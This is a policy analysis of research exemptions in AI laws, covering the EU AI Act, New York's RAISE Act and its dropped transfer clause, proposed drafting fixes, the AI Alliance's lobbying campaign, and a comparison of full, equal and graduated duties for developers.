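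The most common reply is that the exemptions are too narrow. Wernick and Meding point out that even an online demonstration of a research model can count as an AI system under the Act. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the Act's obligations could apply to researchers in many more cases than they realise. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, cite Colonna but worry mainly about small research centres, which often have no compliance staff. They expect these centres to choose safe topics over important ones. They want predictable safe harbours, meaning conditions that guarantee protection to anyone who meets them.

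Another reply is that the research exemption would not protect developers who misuse it. Meszaros and colleagues list four ways to test a medical system on real patients while pretending that it is still in the laboratory. For example, a Belgian company could pay an Indian one to test the system on patients in India, or a developer could split a system into parts and declare only one of them. Meszaros and colleagues describe all four as hypothetical and unlikely to succeed, because the EU AI Act applies to any system that affects people in the EU, wherever it runs. The Indian example is less certain, since the patients are outside the EU. Under Recital 25 of the Act, exempt research must also follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law.

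Colonna and the critics of narrow exemptions can both be right, because an unclear rule favors developers that can afford legal advice. A large company can pay lawyers to structure a project and defend it, while a small lab may comply needlessly or abandon its plans. Which problem matters more depends on whether the developer releases the model. Most universities publish their weights, and the European Commission treats an upload as placing the model on the market, so the exemption is probably too narrow for them. Colonna's concern applies better to a company that keeps a model private and calls the work research. Clearer definitions would reduce both problems, whereas widening or narrowing the exemption would reduce one and worsen the other.

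### The transfer clause that New York dropped

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. If anyone, including a university, transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on all the duties.

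In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the bill's text with wording nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators negotiated some additions to the new text, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports. California's definitions depend on who trained a model and have no transfer clause.

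Suppose Columbia University trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations as academic research and sells all the rights to a spin-off. Under the June text, the spin-off would have become a large developer on the day of the sale. Under the final wording, the spin-off is probably not a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. Columbia might lose its exemption because of the sale and have to publish a transparency report, but the spin-off would be running the model with no duty under the act to report an accident.

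The June clause also had a serious gap. It applied only if the university kept none of the rights, but universities usually license their inventions and reserve the right to use them in teaching and research. The clause would therefore not have applied under a typical license, even one that gave the spin-off every commercial right.

The June bill also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed that rule, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. A spin-off can therefore avoid New York's act by training a small model to imitate an exempt university's large one.

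### Drafting that closes the gaps

A few changes in wording would deal with most of these arrangements:

- A person who has a model trained on their behalf counts as its developer, alongside whoever does the training.
- Anyone who buys a model from an exempt developer, or gets an exclusive licence to it, takes on the developer's duties from that date.
- The revenue test counts every organisation that receives the unreleased weights for commercial use, whether or not it controls the developer.
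- Sharing a model with an affiliate, a sponsor or a consortium's company members ends the exemption, just as a public release does.

The rule on buyers should cover exclusive licences because of the gap in the June clause. The rule on revenue would apply to the ten companies and their charity, but not to a consortium of universities unless a company received the weights for commercial use.

An exemption that ends on release also creates a timing problem. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether somebody must check a trained model's compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. But some precautions, such as filtering the data and protecting checkpoints, cannot wait until release. A theft would not count as a release, so the exemption would still apply if the weights were stolen.

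Legislators could solve much of this by exempting only labs that record their data sources, their compute, any starting model and who has access to the checkpoints. A lab that never released its model would only have to keep these records. If it decided to release the model, it could use them as evidence for a proper assessment. The exemption should end early enough for the lab to finish that assessment before anyone can download the weights.

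Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model that turns out to be commercially valuable retroactively loses its exemption. It should not, because the threat of liability for past work would discourage honest researchers from sharing useful results. Meszaros and colleagues also suggest transparency requirements for research projects with private partners. Naming each sponsor and its rights to the results would take little time and make most of the five arrangements visible.

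### The AI Alliance's campaign against the RAISE Act

The campaign against New York's bill also invoked academia. The AI Alliance describes itself as a nonprofit with more than 190 member organisations that promotes open AI development. It works alongside a trade association, the AI Alliance Association. In a letter to New York's legislative leaders on June 10, 2025, AI Alliance (2025) called the bill's obligations unworkable, especially for open-source developers, and claimed to represent "academic experts" among others. Only the association signed the letter, which named no university.

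The Alliance then bought advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" on Meta's platforms, starting on November 23, 2025. Field estimated from Meta's public records that the campaign probably cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance's members included Meta, IBM and Intel, as well as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania.

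Field asked these institutions whether they knew of their connection to the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment before publication. The evidence shows that the universities belonged to the organisation behind the advertisements, but not that any of them paid for the campaign, approved it or knew about it. The Verge's headline, which called universities "part of the push" against the bill, therefore goes further than the evidence. Field also lists some universities' partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are weak evidence about this campaign because neither company is among the Alliance members named in the article.

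The AI Alliance criticised the exemption for academic research, even though its members New York University and Cornell stood to benefit from it. The Alliance complained that companies' own research had no equivalent exemption, and warned that corporate laboratories might leave the state or end their collaborations with its universities. The amNewYork opinion article *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law* made a similar prediction about joint research. Both were responding to the June bill, which was stricter than the final act. The final act is not in force, so nobody can yet test the prediction.

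The Alliance's advertisements were a small part of the opposition. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that another opponent, AIN, spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements from June to early August, about three times as much as the Alliance. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that the pressure during the final negotiations came from venture capitalists and industry groups. The Alliance's campaign began less than three weeks before reports of the governor's rewrite, but no public evidence links the two.

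### Full exemption, equal duties or graduated duties

Legislators could exempt universities and nonprofits completely, apply the same duties to every developer, or start with light duties and add more as the model's risk increases.

| Policy | What it would miss | Whom it would burden |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Every dangerous model from a university or nonprofit, and company projects routed through one | Companies that compete with exempt labs |
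| Equal duties above 10^26 operations | Dangerous models below the threshold | No academic developer at present |
| Equal duties at every size | Very little, if regulators could enforce them | Small labs, above all those that only adapt models |
| Duties that grow with risk | Dangers that nobody recognises in time | Labs with very large or hazardous models, and the officials who judge the risk |

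Three projects show the difference: a university's general-purpose model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of about $167 million, a small genome model that predicts how viruses spread between people, and a $14,000 project to fine-tune an open-weight model for translating legal documents.

A full exemption would leave the $167 million model, the genome model and the translation project unregulated. Equal duties above the present American threshold would cover only the $167 million model and miss the genome model, which may be the most dangerous. Equal duties at every size would cover the genome model too, but would also impose a $120,000 assessment on the translation project. The Center for Data Innovation warns that covering too many harmless models also makes a regime meant for exceptional risks less targeted. Graduated duties could cover the large model and the genome model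 while requiring almost nothing of the translators, provided the law based those duties on hazardous subject matter as well as compute.

A full exemption at the American threshold currently helps nobody, because no academic or nonprofit developer has trained a model large enough to reach that threshold. Any that can do so in the future will be able to afford compliance, and their models may be powerful enough to justify the obligations.

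Graduated duties would be harder to administer. Someone would have to decide which data and abilities are hazardous, and developers may stop just short of each step. A lab that planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5% and avoid every duty that began at 10^26. It would have less reason to do so if duties increased in several small steps rather than one large one.

Basing a developer's duties on a model's abilities, its subject and how widely the developer shares it would remove much of the incentive to misuse research exemptions. A company would gain little by paying a university to train the model or by putting a charity in charge. The duties would also continue if a university passed a model to a spin-off, as long as the law applied them to the new owner.
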